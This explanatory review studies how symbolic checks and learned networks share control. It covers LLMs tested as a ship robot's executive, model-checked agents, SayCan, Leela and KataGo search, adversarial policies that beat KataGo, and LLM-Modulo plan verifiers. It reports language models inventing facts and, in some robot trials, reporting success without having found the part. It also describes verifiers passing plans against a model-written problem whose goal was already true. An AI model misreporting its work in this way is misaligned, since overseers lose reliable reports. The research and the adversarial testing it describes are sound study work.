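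In the test scenario, a mechanic on a ship, Daniel, tells the robot that an engine is overheating. OntoAgent searches its causal knowledge and offers two equally weighted explanations, a blocked pipe or a faulty thermostat. The maintenance log shows that the thermostat is old, and Daniel asks for a new one. OntoAgent detects that it has too little information about the part to fetch it, so it asks Daniel. Then it commands the tactical layer, which controls the robot's movements, to find the thermostat, pick it up, bring it back and put it down.

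Oruganti and colleagues replaced OntoAgent with six language models in turn and kept the tactical layer, the perception system and the scenario the same. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Each ran five times with only its own knowledge and five times with a tool that retrieved OntoAgent's procedures, written in English, for a total of 30 trials per condition.

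| Measure | OntoAgent | Models alone | Models with procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted before checking the part's features and location | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Invented features of the part | 0% | 100% | 57% |
| Suggested causes before consulting the log | 100% | 7% | 70% |
| Invented facts per trial | 0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Chose the right search command | 100% | 57% | 93% |
| Failed irrecoverably after the wrong command | 0% | 43% | 7% |
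| Completed the task | 100% | 47% | 83% |

The procedures improved every measure except the number of invented facts, where the small difference could easily be chance. The models also sounded more careful, expressing uncertainty about their diagnosis in 93 per cent of trials, up from 43 per cent, but they didn't invent fewer facts. Larger models weren't reliably better. Haiku 4.5, one of the smaller ones, improved most, and Gemini 3 Pro didn't improve at all.

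This swap test on the executive gives clear evidence about control, since changing the strategic layer changed the robot's behaviour a great deal. It's weaker evidence for Oruganti and colleagues' conclusion that the models' failures are architectural and that a symbolic system should keep authority over decisions.

One reason is that they took OntoAgent's own behaviour in this scenario as the standard, so OntoAgent scores perfectly on every row by definition. Some rows also measure how the work is done more than its result. For example, a human mechanic who read the service log before guessing at causes would fail the third row. With the procedures available, the models completed 25 of 30 trials and acted prematurely in 18, so in at least 13 trials a model acted too early by this standard and still finished the job.

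The experiment also used only one scenario. OntoAgent's builders had written scripts that covered it, so the experiment doesn't show how OntoAgent would do on a problem its scripts don't cover. Oruganti and colleagues acknowledge the single scenario and the small number of trials, and note that the models received OntoAgent's procedures but not its full store of concepts.

Another reason to doubt that the second condition equalised knowledge is that the models had to call a tool to see the procedures, and GPT-5 Mini never did. Opus 4.6 retrieved the procedure for fetching an object in 80 per cent of its trials and followed it in none, which better supports the view of Oruganti and colleagues. But a short program that blocked every physical command until the part's features were known would have prevented that failure, whichever model did the planning. They reply that such additions gradually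 rebuild what a cognitive architecture already provides. That may be so, but it's an argument for symbolic checks, which a system can have without a symbolic planner.

Other evidence does suggest that language models make unreliable robot executives. Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, put a language model in charge of two robots and found that it made errors in following instructions, behaved inconsistently and was very sensitive to the wording of the prompt. But they could move the system to a different robot and a different kind of task mostly by rewriting the prompt and connecting the system to the new robot's skills, an advantage that OntoAgent can't easily match.

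### What a command leaves open

HARMONIC's SEARCH and WAYPOINT commands can both send the robot to the stores area for the thermostat. With SEARCH, the tactical layer drives the robot, scans for the object and stops when it detects it. With WAYPOINT, the tactical layer only drives the robot to a stored location, so the strategic layer must monitor the perception data and send a STOP command at the right moment.

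The strategic layer is too slow to watch for the thermostat while the robot moves. If the robot moves at one metre per second and the strategic layer takes two seconds to respond, the robot stops two metres too late. All 15 trials in which a language model chose WAYPOINT failed. In about half of them the robot got stuck in a loop, and in about a quarter the model reported success without having found the thermostat. OntoAgent chooses SEARCH because its scripts record which layer must watch for the object.

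So the more reliable command gives the executive less control. SEARCH(stores-zone, thermostat) specifies a place and an object, but not the route, the speed, the order in which the robot scans the shelves, or how closely something must resemble a thermostat for the robot to stop.

The last of these raises the problem of omission again. Throughout the search, the tactical layer proposes one object at a time. When it finds a likely one, it stops and sends a description to OntoAgent, which compares the object with the part Daniel wants and can reject it. But OntoAgent receives no description of a thermostat that the tactical layer drove past.

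This was harmless in the experiment, where the robot identified objects by printed markers. Oruganti and colleagues plan to use learned visual recognition instead. The tactical layer can also run learned movement policies and vision-language-action models (networks that turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands), but the study didn't evaluate either.

A small formula shows what is at stake. Let $T(c)$ be the set of ways in which the lower layer might carry out command $c$, and let $U(\tau)$ be the score the executive would give to a particular way $\tau$ if it could see it. By choosing $c$, the executive guarantees itself only

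$$\min_{\tau \in T(c)} U(\tau).$$

Suppose a search by a clear route scores 9, a search that brushes past Daniel scores 2, and waiting scores 5. An executive that scores the search by its clear route will choose it over waiting, even though searching guarantees only a 2. The executive could add a condition to the command, such as a minimum distance from people, and this removes the bad routes from $T(c)$ if the lower layer enforces it. Engineers can often work out what $T(c)$ contains for a conventional controller, but for a learned policy it includes whatever the network does in situations that nobody tested.

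### Correct choices from wrong beliefs

Mathematical proof can establish much about a symbolic executive. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, apply it to *belief-desire-intention* agents. These programs store beliefs (information about the world), desires (long-term goals), intentions (the goals they are currently pursuing), and plans for what to do when certain beliefs and goals are present. A belief is an entry in the program's memory and can be false.

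Their method is *model checking*, in which software explores every possible run of a program to see whether a property always holds. They check the code that the robot will actually run, which avoids the risk that a simplified model of it leaves out a bug. For safety, one would like to prove that nothing bad ever happens, written $\Box\neg\text{bad}$, where $\Box$ means "at all future moments". That would require an accurate model of the whole world around the robot. Dennis and colleagues prove something more modest:

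$$\Box\,\mathbf{B}\,\neg\text{bad},$$

where $\mathbf{B}$ means "the agent believes". At every moment, the agent believes that nothing bad is happening. This shows that it never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. They say plainly that the guarantee covers the system's decisions and doesn't extend to their effects in the world.

One of their examples is a robot that searches a collapsed building, represented as a grid of nine squares, for a buried person. It may leave once it has found the person or decided that the area is empty. The model checker tried every combination of sensor reports and confirmed that

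$$\Box\big(\mathbf{B}\,\text{can leave} \Rightarrow (\mathbf{B}\,\text{found} \lor \mathbf{B}\,\text{area empty})\big).$$

Whenever the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. To prove that the robot really finds the person, Dennis and colleagues have to add three assumptions: the sensors report a person exactly when the robot is in the same square as one, the robot is always where it believes it is, and the person doesn't move.

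Suppose the sensor is a neural network that labels camera images, and it labels a dust-covered person in the fifth square as rubble. The program records the square as empty. After the ninth square it concludes that the whole area is empty, and the robot leaves. Every choice is correct given the program's beliefs, and the proved property holds throughout, but the robot leaves a person behind because the assumption about the sensors is false.

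Modest error rates add up over a search. Suppose the network misses 5 per cent of people, reports a person in 2 per cent of empty squares, and makes its errors independently. A false report also ends the search, because the robot treats it as a real find. If the person is equally likely to be anywhere in the search order, the robot finds them about 88 per cent of the time, whereas the proof guarantees that it always finds them with perfect sensors.

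Because the proof covers every pattern of sensor reports, including false ones, engineers can retrain or replace the network without proving the property again. For the same reason, the proof doesn't show how often the reports are true. The approach is still in use. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends the same model checker and gives as a sample property that the robot will eventually *believe* it has reached its goal.

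The translation into symbols can go wrong even when the original observation was right. In *Synergistic Integration of Large Language Models and Cognitive Architectures for Robust AI*, Romero, Zimmerman and colleagues (2023) suggest using language models to write the state description for a symbolic reasoner, with an assistant for people with visual impairments as the intended application. In a trial, they gave ChatGPT a description of a street with a clock tower in the background, and it produced symbols that placed the tower to one side of the street. A symbolic route planner would have no basis for rejecting that position.

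### SayCan

SayCan, the kitchen robot with a fixed menu of skills, has very little symbolic reasoning in its executive. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, give each skill a short description, such as "pick up the sponge". A language model estimates the probability that the description is a sensible next step for the user's instruction $i$. A second learned component, a *value function*, estimates the probability that the robot would succeed at the skill in its current state $s$. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product:

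$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; p(\text{success} \mid s, \pi)\; p(\pi \mid i).$$

If someone spills a drink and the sponge is out of sight, the language model might give "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3, while the value function gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the scores gives 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot goes to find a sponge. It repeats the calculation for each step until the highest-scoring option is "done".

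Because of the menu, SayCan can never choose to vacuum up the spill, which a language model on its own may suggest but this robot can't do. The learned components still decide among the actions on the menu. The formula is easy to read, but it contains nothing about kitchens, spills or safety.

Ahn and colleagues tested the language model's effect on the robot by replacing it. With Google's PaLM, the robot chose a correct sequence of skills for 84 per cent of 101 instructions and carried out 74 per cent successfully. With an older model, FLAN, and everything else unchanged, it chose correctly for 70 per cent and succeeded on 61 per cent. With PaLM but no value function, it chose correctly for 67 per cent. On instructions that depended on the state of the robot and its surroundings, removing the value function reduced correct choices from 64 to 18 per cent. The language model accounted for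 65 per cent of the errors. Each learned component therefore has a large effect on what the robot does.

The skills were learned too, and choosing the right skill didn't guarantee success. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for using drawers, the robot planned correctly for all 21 requests but completed only a third of them, because the learned movements failed when it had to perform several in a row.

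## Chess and Go engines with the network swapped under a fixed search

Replacing SayCan's language model changed the robot's choices a good deal, but SayCan, unlike the strongest chess and Go engines, has almost no way to correct a bad suggestion. In many of these engines, a neural network suggests moves and a search program then explores where those moves lead, sometimes millions of times per turn. The engines are also good test subjects because the games' rules are exact and researchers can replace the network's suggestions without changing anything else.

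### How the search works

Many of these engines follow AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its network has two outputs, or *heads*. In any position, the *policy head* gives every legal move $a$ a probability $P_a$, called the *prior*. The *value head* estimates how the game will end, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The policy head is the proposer, and the value head does most of the scoring. According to *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020), the learned prior and value are among AlphaZero's main differences from earlier programs with similar search methods.

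The search builds a tree of positions, starting from the one on the board. For each move it stores a visit count $n_a$ and the average value $Q_a$ of the positions it has reached through that move. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, set out the procedure, which in outline runs like this:

1. Start at the root. At each position, add up the visit counts of all its moves to get $N$, and follow the move with the highest value of
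$$Q_a + \frac{c\,P_a\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a}.$$
2. On reaching a position that isn't in the tree yet, run the network on it once to get its value and the priors of its moves.
3. Pass the value back along the path and update the averages. The sign flips at every move, since what is good for one player is bad for the other.
4. Repeat until the budget of visits runs out, then play the move that has the most visits at the root.

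In the selection formula, $Q_a$ is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. It shrinks each time the search visits the move and grows slowly while the search visits other moves, so the search eventually visits neglected moves. The constant $c$ sets how much the bonus counts. The prior affects the engine's choice only through this bonus, and with a budget of one node the engine plays the policy head's top move.

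The rules and the search are symbolic. Exact code determines which moves are legal, when the game is over and who has won. The scores, however, come largely from the neural network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, scores checkmates, stalemates and draws by rule and gets the value of every other position from the network.

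### What the prior can and can't decide

An example shows how a poor prior delays a good move. Suppose a player has two legal moves, a quiet one and a sacrifice. The constant $c$ is 1.5, unvisited moves start with a $Q$ of 0, and the search visits the quiet move first. Every visit to the quiet move returns a value of 0.1, and every visit to the sacrifice returns 0.9.

If the sacrifice has a prior of 20 per cent, the search first tries it after four visits to the quiet move, and it becomes the most visited move at the ninth visit. If its prior is 2 per cent, the search first tries it after 78 visits, and it becomes the most visited move only at the 157th. An engine limited to 100 visits would therefore play the quiet move, even though the sacrifice has a far higher average value in its search.

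The prior matters longer when the moves are close in value. Suppose the better move leads by $\delta$ in value but trails by $\Delta P$ in prior. The search tends to keep the totals of the two moves about equal, so setting both visit counts to half of $N$ gives the point where the better move catches up:

$$N \approx \left(\frac{2c\,\Delta P}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

With priors of 80 and 20 per cent, a lead of 0.1 takes about 320 visits to show, and a lead of 0.01 takes about 32,000. If the two values are equal, the visits stay roughly in proportion to the priors however long the search runs, and the proposer decides. So the search can overrule the proposer about clear mistakes, but the proposer still settles close calls. (Real engines refine the formula. Leela's $c$ grows slowly with the number of visits, for instance.)

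Stockfish, another chess engine, doesn't use a learned prior. It generates all the legal moves by rule, and hand-written heuristics determine which lines it examines less deeply. Its neural network only evaluates positions. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish can search more than 500 million positions per second. AlphaZero's tree also has a branch for every legal move, according to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), so strictly speaking its proposer can't exclude a move. But a move with a tiny prior may get no visits before the search ends, which has the same effect as excluding it.

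One could also remove the prior from an AlphaZero-style engine. Grupen and colleagues use a rule that tries each legal move once and favours those leading to the positions with the highest values. The policy head then has no influence on the choice, but any error in the value head affects it directly. The full search also depends on the value head, though less strongly. According to *Targeted Search Control*, the search improves on the prior as long as the value estimates are accurate enough.

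### Two priors for the same chess engine

In the 2026 version of their study, Sandmann and colleagues report a nearly ideal swap test of the proposer. They first took one of Leela's networks, which has 15 layers, and switched off the contribution of the later layers to see which move the policy head would have favoured at each stage. In thousands of chess puzzles with one clearly winning move, an intermediate layer ranked that move first, but the final layer preferred another. They call these *forgotten puzzles*.

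In one position, the winning move gives up a rook. Its probability was 88 per cent at the tenth layer, by the paper's numbering, and 61 per cent just before the final layer, but only 12 per cent in the output, where a safer rook move led with 40 per cent. The value head judged the position correctly, giving a 98 per cent chance of winning after the sacrifice and a 74 per cent chance of losing after the safer move.

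This was typical of the forgotten puzzles. About 87 per cent involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Yet in 97 per cent the value head rated the position after the correct move higher. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the errors to a tendency to play safe, which works well in ordinary games. To test this, they altered the network's internal signals so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats, and it then solved 72 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

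The swap experiment compared two versions of the engine with the same search procedure and value head. One took its priors from the final layer, as usual, and the other took them from the layer before. The table gives the percentage of puzzles in which each version played the right first move, for 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the normal network solves.

| Search budget (nodes) | Forgotten, final layer | Forgotten, penultimate layer | Solved, final layer | Solved, penultimate layer |
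|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 100.0 | 76.7 |
| 8 | 53.7 | 75.3 | 99.98 | 98.6 |
| 32 | 78.3 | 86.4 | over 99.99 | 99.6 |
| 128 | 92.0 | 94.8 | over 99.99 | 99.9 |
| 800 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.97 |
| 2,048 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 99.99 |

Sandmann and colleagues sorted the puzzles by whether the final layer's top move was correct, so the 0 and 100 per cent in the first row follow from that sorting, and the informative comparison starts at 8 nodes. On forgotten puzzles, changing the prior makes a difference of 22 percentage points at 8 nodes, 3 points at 128 and 0.2 at 2,048. On solved puzzles the normal prior does better, but its lead is down to 1.4 points by 8 nodes. The penultimate layer isn't a better proposer in general, since the full network finished about 600 rating points ahead of it in a tournament without search.

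The proposer's influence fades mainly because the value head is right. Once the search tries the correct move, it visits that move more often because of its high value, and the bonus from the prior matters less and less. The rules of chess also help, because the solution ends in checkmate in 46 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and a search that reaches the mate gets an exact score that doesn't depend on the network.

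Sandmann and colleagues also ran the kind of search that Leela uses in training, which typically stopped after about 860 visits. It missed the solution in only 49 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and Stockfish confirmed that the solution wins in all 49. Most of these failures came from Leela's value head, which rated the position after the solution as losing, so the search spent few visits on it.

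The earlier two-move example shows why this is much harder to correct. If the sacrifice's prior stays at 2 per cent but its first visit returns −0.5 instead of 0.9, the search won't visit it again until it has made about 1,800 visits in all. With the low prior alone, the sacrifice had taken the lead by visit 157.

The swap was clean, but it probably understates how much a proposer can affect the choice of move. The two priors come from the same network and share almost all of their computation, so a separately trained proposer might differ more. Puzzles also have one move that is much better than the rest. In a quiet position with several good moves, the formula above implies that changing the prior could change the move played even after a long search.

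### When both heads are wrong

Leela's value head could correct its policy head because the two made different mistakes. The policy head can also be right when the value head is wrong. Grupen and colleagues trained AlphaZero on noughts and crosses, a game small enough to check every legal position. It learned to play perfectly, but in some winning positions its value head confidently predicted a loss even while its policy head picked the winning move. The errors were largest in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited during training.

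Grupen and colleagues trace the disagreement to AlphaZero's training, which rewards each head for its own accuracy but not for agreeing with the other. AlphaZero played well despite the disagreement, so watching its games would not have revealed it. A modified training method reduced the disagreement by up to 76 per cent and the average value error by up to 55 per cent. The reduction in value error matters more for control, because two heads that agree on a wrong answer are worse than two that disagree.

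KataGo, the strongest open-source Go engine, had this problem. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023) trained other networks, called *adversaries*, to find its weaknesses. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. The adversaries beat KataGo but lost to human amateurs, so they won by exploiting specific flaws rather than by playing good Go.

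The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. KataGo's policy and value heads were both wrong. In 250 games that Wang and colleagues examined, the value head put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5 per cent after its last move, but KataGo won only three. On average, KataGo predicted a win by about 135 points one move before losing by 86.

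Wang and colleagues fixed this with a symbolic rule that prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But a new adversary trained against the patched engine found a second weakness, which the rule didn't cover. KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that connect in a ring, and often fails to detect that such a group is in danger until it is too late to save it. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched network when it played without search.

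More search didn't solve the second problem. The adversary won 97 per cent of games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which already makes KataGo much stronger than any human. The adversary won 82 per cent at a million visits and 72 per cent at 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the 72 per cent could easily be off by 10 percentage points, but a superhuman player should lose hardly any games to an opponent this weak.

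### How much search helped

The falling win rates suggest that search helps somewhat, and Wang and colleagues tested this more directly. An expert player on the team chose ten positions from games KataGo had lost, each its last chance to win. The team then gave KataGo more visits and recorded whether it ranked a winning move first.

| Visits | Positions with a winning move ranked first |
|---|---|
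| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Ten hand-picked positions are a small sample, and they came from games against an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against weak search. The fully trained version was harder to counter. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games the fully trained adversary had won against KataGo at a million visits per move, and gave KataGo a billion visits to find a winning move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

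Leela recovered from nearly all of its bad priors with about 2,000 nodes, while KataGo failed to recover even with about a billion visits. The difference is in the value head. Leela's value head rated the right move as good once the search tried it, but KataGo's rated lost positions as won, so it did not steer the search toward an alternative. Unlimited search would still find the answer, because the rules score finished games exactly. But Go positions often have 200 or more legal moves, which makes more than $10^{18}$ sequences of eight moves. A billion visits can cover only a tiny part of these, and the policy and value heads determine which part.

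It therefore matters a great deal how far the search must go before the value head becomes accurate. In the games with less search, KataGo's decisive mistake came on average 6.4 moves before the adversary could capture the ring. In games at 10 million visits, which the adversary could win only with better-hidden traps, the gap was 8.4 moves. KataGo's evaluations can also be unstable before the capture. *Game analysis*, a collection of annotated games from the same project, describes a game in which KataGo's estimated chance of winning fell from 91 per cent to below 1 per cent in two moves, rose above 99 per cent four moves later, and then swung back and forth again before the capture.

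A later attack on KataGo supports this explanation. It uses a rarely relevant rule about repeated positions to get KataGo to give away two stones. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a research summary, KataGo's developer David Wu commented that both heads have a blind spot here, but it is only two or three moves deep, so search fixes it more easily than it fixes the ring problem. A search can therefore overcome a shared blind spot if the consequences come soon enough for it to reach a position that the value head judges correctly.

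### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness. Each made KataGo or a similar engine harder for the original adversary to beat, but new adversaries overcame all three.

The first was practice on positions with the dangerous rings, from which a small share of KataGo's training games has started since December 2022. The resulting networks didn't lose to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against them, one of which won 65 per cent of games against a network from December 2023 at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that its win rate fell to 27 per cent at 65,536 visits. After KataGo had also practised against that attack, another adversary won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

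For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary to beat the engine, trained the engine to beat the adversary, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final engine beat nearly all the attacks it had trained against, but it still had weaknesses, and a modest search made up for only some of them. One adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the engine's computing power, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The final adversary, which had used about a quarter as much computing power as the engine, still won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits.

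The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go engine with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Their engine reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. At 65,536 visits, it still lost 78 per cent of its games to an adversary trained against it. They conclude that the weakness comes from either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning more generally, rather than from convolution.

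Wu's explanation fits the first of these. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, and what it learns about ordinary fights between groups doesn't carry over to them well enough. Rings also differ in size, in the space inside them and in the strength of the stones around them, and practice on one kind barely helps with the others. A human beginner can learn the general idea from a short explanation.

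The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any single fixed attack took little computation. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In the arms race, though, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, so building such a collection would take a lot of computation.

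*ResTNet* (2024), which mixes convolutional and transformer layers, substantially reduced the ring attack's success rate from 70 per cent, though Tseng and colleagues note that it remained vulnerable on a set of ring positions. KataGo switched its main training run to transformers in August 2026, and its developers report that the new networks are stronger and more efficient. Greater strength is weak evidence that the flaw has gone, since the networks that lost to these adversaries were already far better than any human. The result with the vision transformer is another reason to doubt that it has.

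None of these defences gives the engine a scorer trained separately from its proposer. In KataGo, as in Leela, the head that proposes moves and the head that scores positions share a network and learn from the same games, so both get little training on kinds of position that are rare in those games. Because Stockfish's evaluation and search differed from Leela's, it could confirm the 49 winning moves that Leela's training search had missed.

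## Language models whose plans are checked by exact verifiers

Unlike KataGo's value head, the scorer in formal planning can be an ordinary program that applies the task's rules exactly and shares no training data with the proposer. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which a language model guesses a plan, such a program checks it, and the system releases the plan only if it passes.

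### The LLM-Modulo loop

A planning task consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold after it. Researchers usually write tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), with one file for the actions (the *domain*) and another for the objects, starting state and goal (the *problem*). An LLM-Modulo system then works in a loop:

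1. The language model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. If a critic needs the plan in another format, a translator rewrites it. The translator is often a language model too.
3. A bank of critics examines the plan. Hard critics check that it is correct. For PDDL the usual one is VAL, a program that steps through the plan and confirms that every precondition holds and that the goal is true at the end. Soft critics judge things like style or a user's preferences, and may themselves be language models.
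4. A controller turns the objections into a new prompt, which may just ask for another attempt, name one error or list them all.
5. The loop repeats until every hard critic accepts a plan or the budget runs out.

The hard critics have to be separate from the model. When researchers in the same group had GPT-4 check its own solutions to graph-colouring puzzles, it did worse than with no checking, because it rejected some correct colourings and settled on wrong ones.

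Besides rejecting plans, critics can steer the next attempt with their error messages, as the robot's reasons for rejection did in STARS, and can even suggest part of a plan. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026) uses a checker to improve the prompt in advance. A symbolic simulator finds the first illegal step in a practice plan, such as walking through a wall, and adds the correct answer for that step to the prompt. After 60 practice problems on an 8-by-8 grid, 89 per cent of DeepSeek V3's plans were legal, compared with 59 per cent for the best alternative method. But the checker doesn't run on new problems, so it couldn't reject the 11 per cent of plans that were illegal.

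### What a sound verifier leaves open

A planning system is *sound* if every plan it releases is valid, meaning that each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the goal holds at the end. It is *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists. LLM-Modulo gets its soundness from the hard critics. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that its completeness depends on the language model, since the critics can't accept a plan that the model never writes.

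Suppose there are four blocks. C is on A, and B and D are on the table with nothing on them. The goal is to have A on B. A robot can move one block at a time, if nothing is on top of that block, to the table or onto another clear block.

| Plan | Steps | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A onto B | Invalid, because C is on A |
| 2 | C to the table, then A onto B | Valid |
| 3 | C onto D, then A onto B | Valid |

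Plan 3 leaves D under C. This matters if somebody needs D next, but the goal doesn't mention D, so the verifier gives plans 2 and 3 the same verdict. The loop stops at the first plan that passes, so the language model determines which of the two the robot carries out.

If the model's attempts are independent draws from a distribution $p$, and $V$ is the set of valid plans, a loop that runs until something passes releases a valid plan $\pi$ with probability

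$$\Pr(\text{release } \pi) = \frac{p(\pi)}{\sum_{\pi' \in V} p(\pi')}.$$

Suppose the model writes plan 1 in 60 per cent of attempts, plan 2 in 10 per cent and plan 3 in 30 per cent, and the verifier rejects only plan 1. The system then releases plan 3 in 75 per cent of cases and plan 2 in the rest. Plan 3 is three times as likely as plan 2 both before and after the check. Error messages change the model's probabilities $p$ between rounds, but they describe the fault in plan 1 and don't indicate which of the other two is better.

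An engineer can give the executive a real choice by collecting several valid plans and ranking them with a written rule, or by adding "D is clear" to the goal. A soft critic could also rank the plans, but if that critic is a language model, a neural network is again selecting the plan.

### How far models can now plan

The 2024 paper's title fairly summarized the evidence at the time. On average, about 12 per cent of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. In Blocksworld, a standard set of block-stacking tasks, the best of six models solved 59 per cent. In Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same structure but misleading names, none solved even 5 per cent.

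Feedback from the verifier VAL raised success to 82 per cent in Blocksworld within 15 rounds and to 70 per cent in Logistics, a package-delivery domain. VAL checked plans just as exactly in Mystery Blocksworld, but the models seldom wrote a valid one, and success reached only about 10 per cent.

Newer language models can sometimes plan, contrary to earlier blanket claims. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models and classical planners 360 new tasks from eight competition domains and checked every plan with VAL. They also replaced all the names in the tasks with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

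| System | Tasks solved | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5 found one valid plan with 1,729 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the eight domains from their structure even with random names, so memory may have helped it there. Memory doesn't explain its results in the other four, where it solved nearly as many tasks as with the original names.

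The models' results varied by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in one domain but only 16 of 45 in another, where LAMA solved 34. The models also needed far more computing resources. The classical planners used a single processor core and 8 GiB of memory, and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. No language model is sound or complete by itself, and Corrêa and colleagues had to discard the plans that VAL rejected.

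Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026), in *SokoBench*, report an apparently much lower limit. Each puzzle is a straight corridor with a player at one end, a goal at the other and one box between them to push. Accuracy fell steadily once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, which they attribute mainly to miscounting. If a model loses count with probability $p_w$ at each step, it solves a corridor of length $\ell$ with probability of about $(1-p_w)^{\ell}$. An error rate of 1 per cent per step gives 78 per cent success at 25 steps and 37 per cent at 100.

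SokoBench tested DeepSeek R1 and two smaller OpenAI models, capped the length of their reasoning, and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the shortest solution. Monti and colleagues suspect that the models' architecture limits how far they can plan. I doubt it, because other language models have produced valid plans of several hundred steps. SokoBench is better evidence that a model can fail at a trivial task than that no model can plan past 25 moves.

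A robot's *task-and-motion planner* decides both what to do and how to do it, including where to put each object so that nothing collides. In *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning*, Mendez-Mendez (2025) built 16 versions of such planners in which a language model replaced one or more components and the rest of the system checked its output. In 13,750 runs with a limit of 300 seconds each, these versions succeeded less often overall than the engineered planners, took longer when they succeeded, and used orders of magnitude more computation. In the hardest domain, with several rovers collecting samples, only an engineered planner solved at least 30 per cent of the problems.

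Models that answered immediately nearly always did as well as or better than models that reasoned first. A fast model produces more candidates in the same time, and the checker removes the bad ones. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, all built for speed rather than maximum ability, so a stronger model might narrow the gap in success rates, though probably not the gap in cost.

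The verifier changes fewer outcomes as the model gets better at planning. When 12 per cent of the model's plans are valid, the verifier rejects most of what the model proposes. If 95 per cent were valid, it would reject one plan in twenty, and the system would carry out the model's first plan the rest of the time.

### When the model also writes the formal problem

VAL needs a PDDL file, but people usually state their goals in ordinary language. If the language model writes the file as well as the plan, VAL checks the plan against the model's version of the problem, which may differ from the user's.

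Let $V$ be the set of plans that are valid for the problem the user has in mind, and $V'$ the set that is valid for the model's file. The verifier establishes that the plan is in $V'$. The user is safe only if

$$V' \subseteq V.$$

Leaving out part of the goal makes $V'$ larger. If the user asks for A on B with D left clear, and the model writes only "A on B", plan 3 passes the check even though it leaves D covered.

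Monti and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a classical planner to use. A person had written and verified the domain file, so the model only had to describe the corridor. Accuracy improved modestly. Only seven failures in 320 runs came from syntax errors, and most of the others came from well-formed files that described the wrong puzzle. In many cases the plan moved the player in the right direction but stopped short, as would happen if the file made the corridor too short. The plan was correct for the file, so checking it against that file would not have caught the error.

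Mendez-Mendez had language models write the domain as well as the problem, and the models frequently produced plans that were valid in their own version but invalid in the true one. Some models left out the requirement that the robot avoid collisions. Others described a starting state in which the goal was already true, which makes an empty plan valid, so a sound verifier will accept it.

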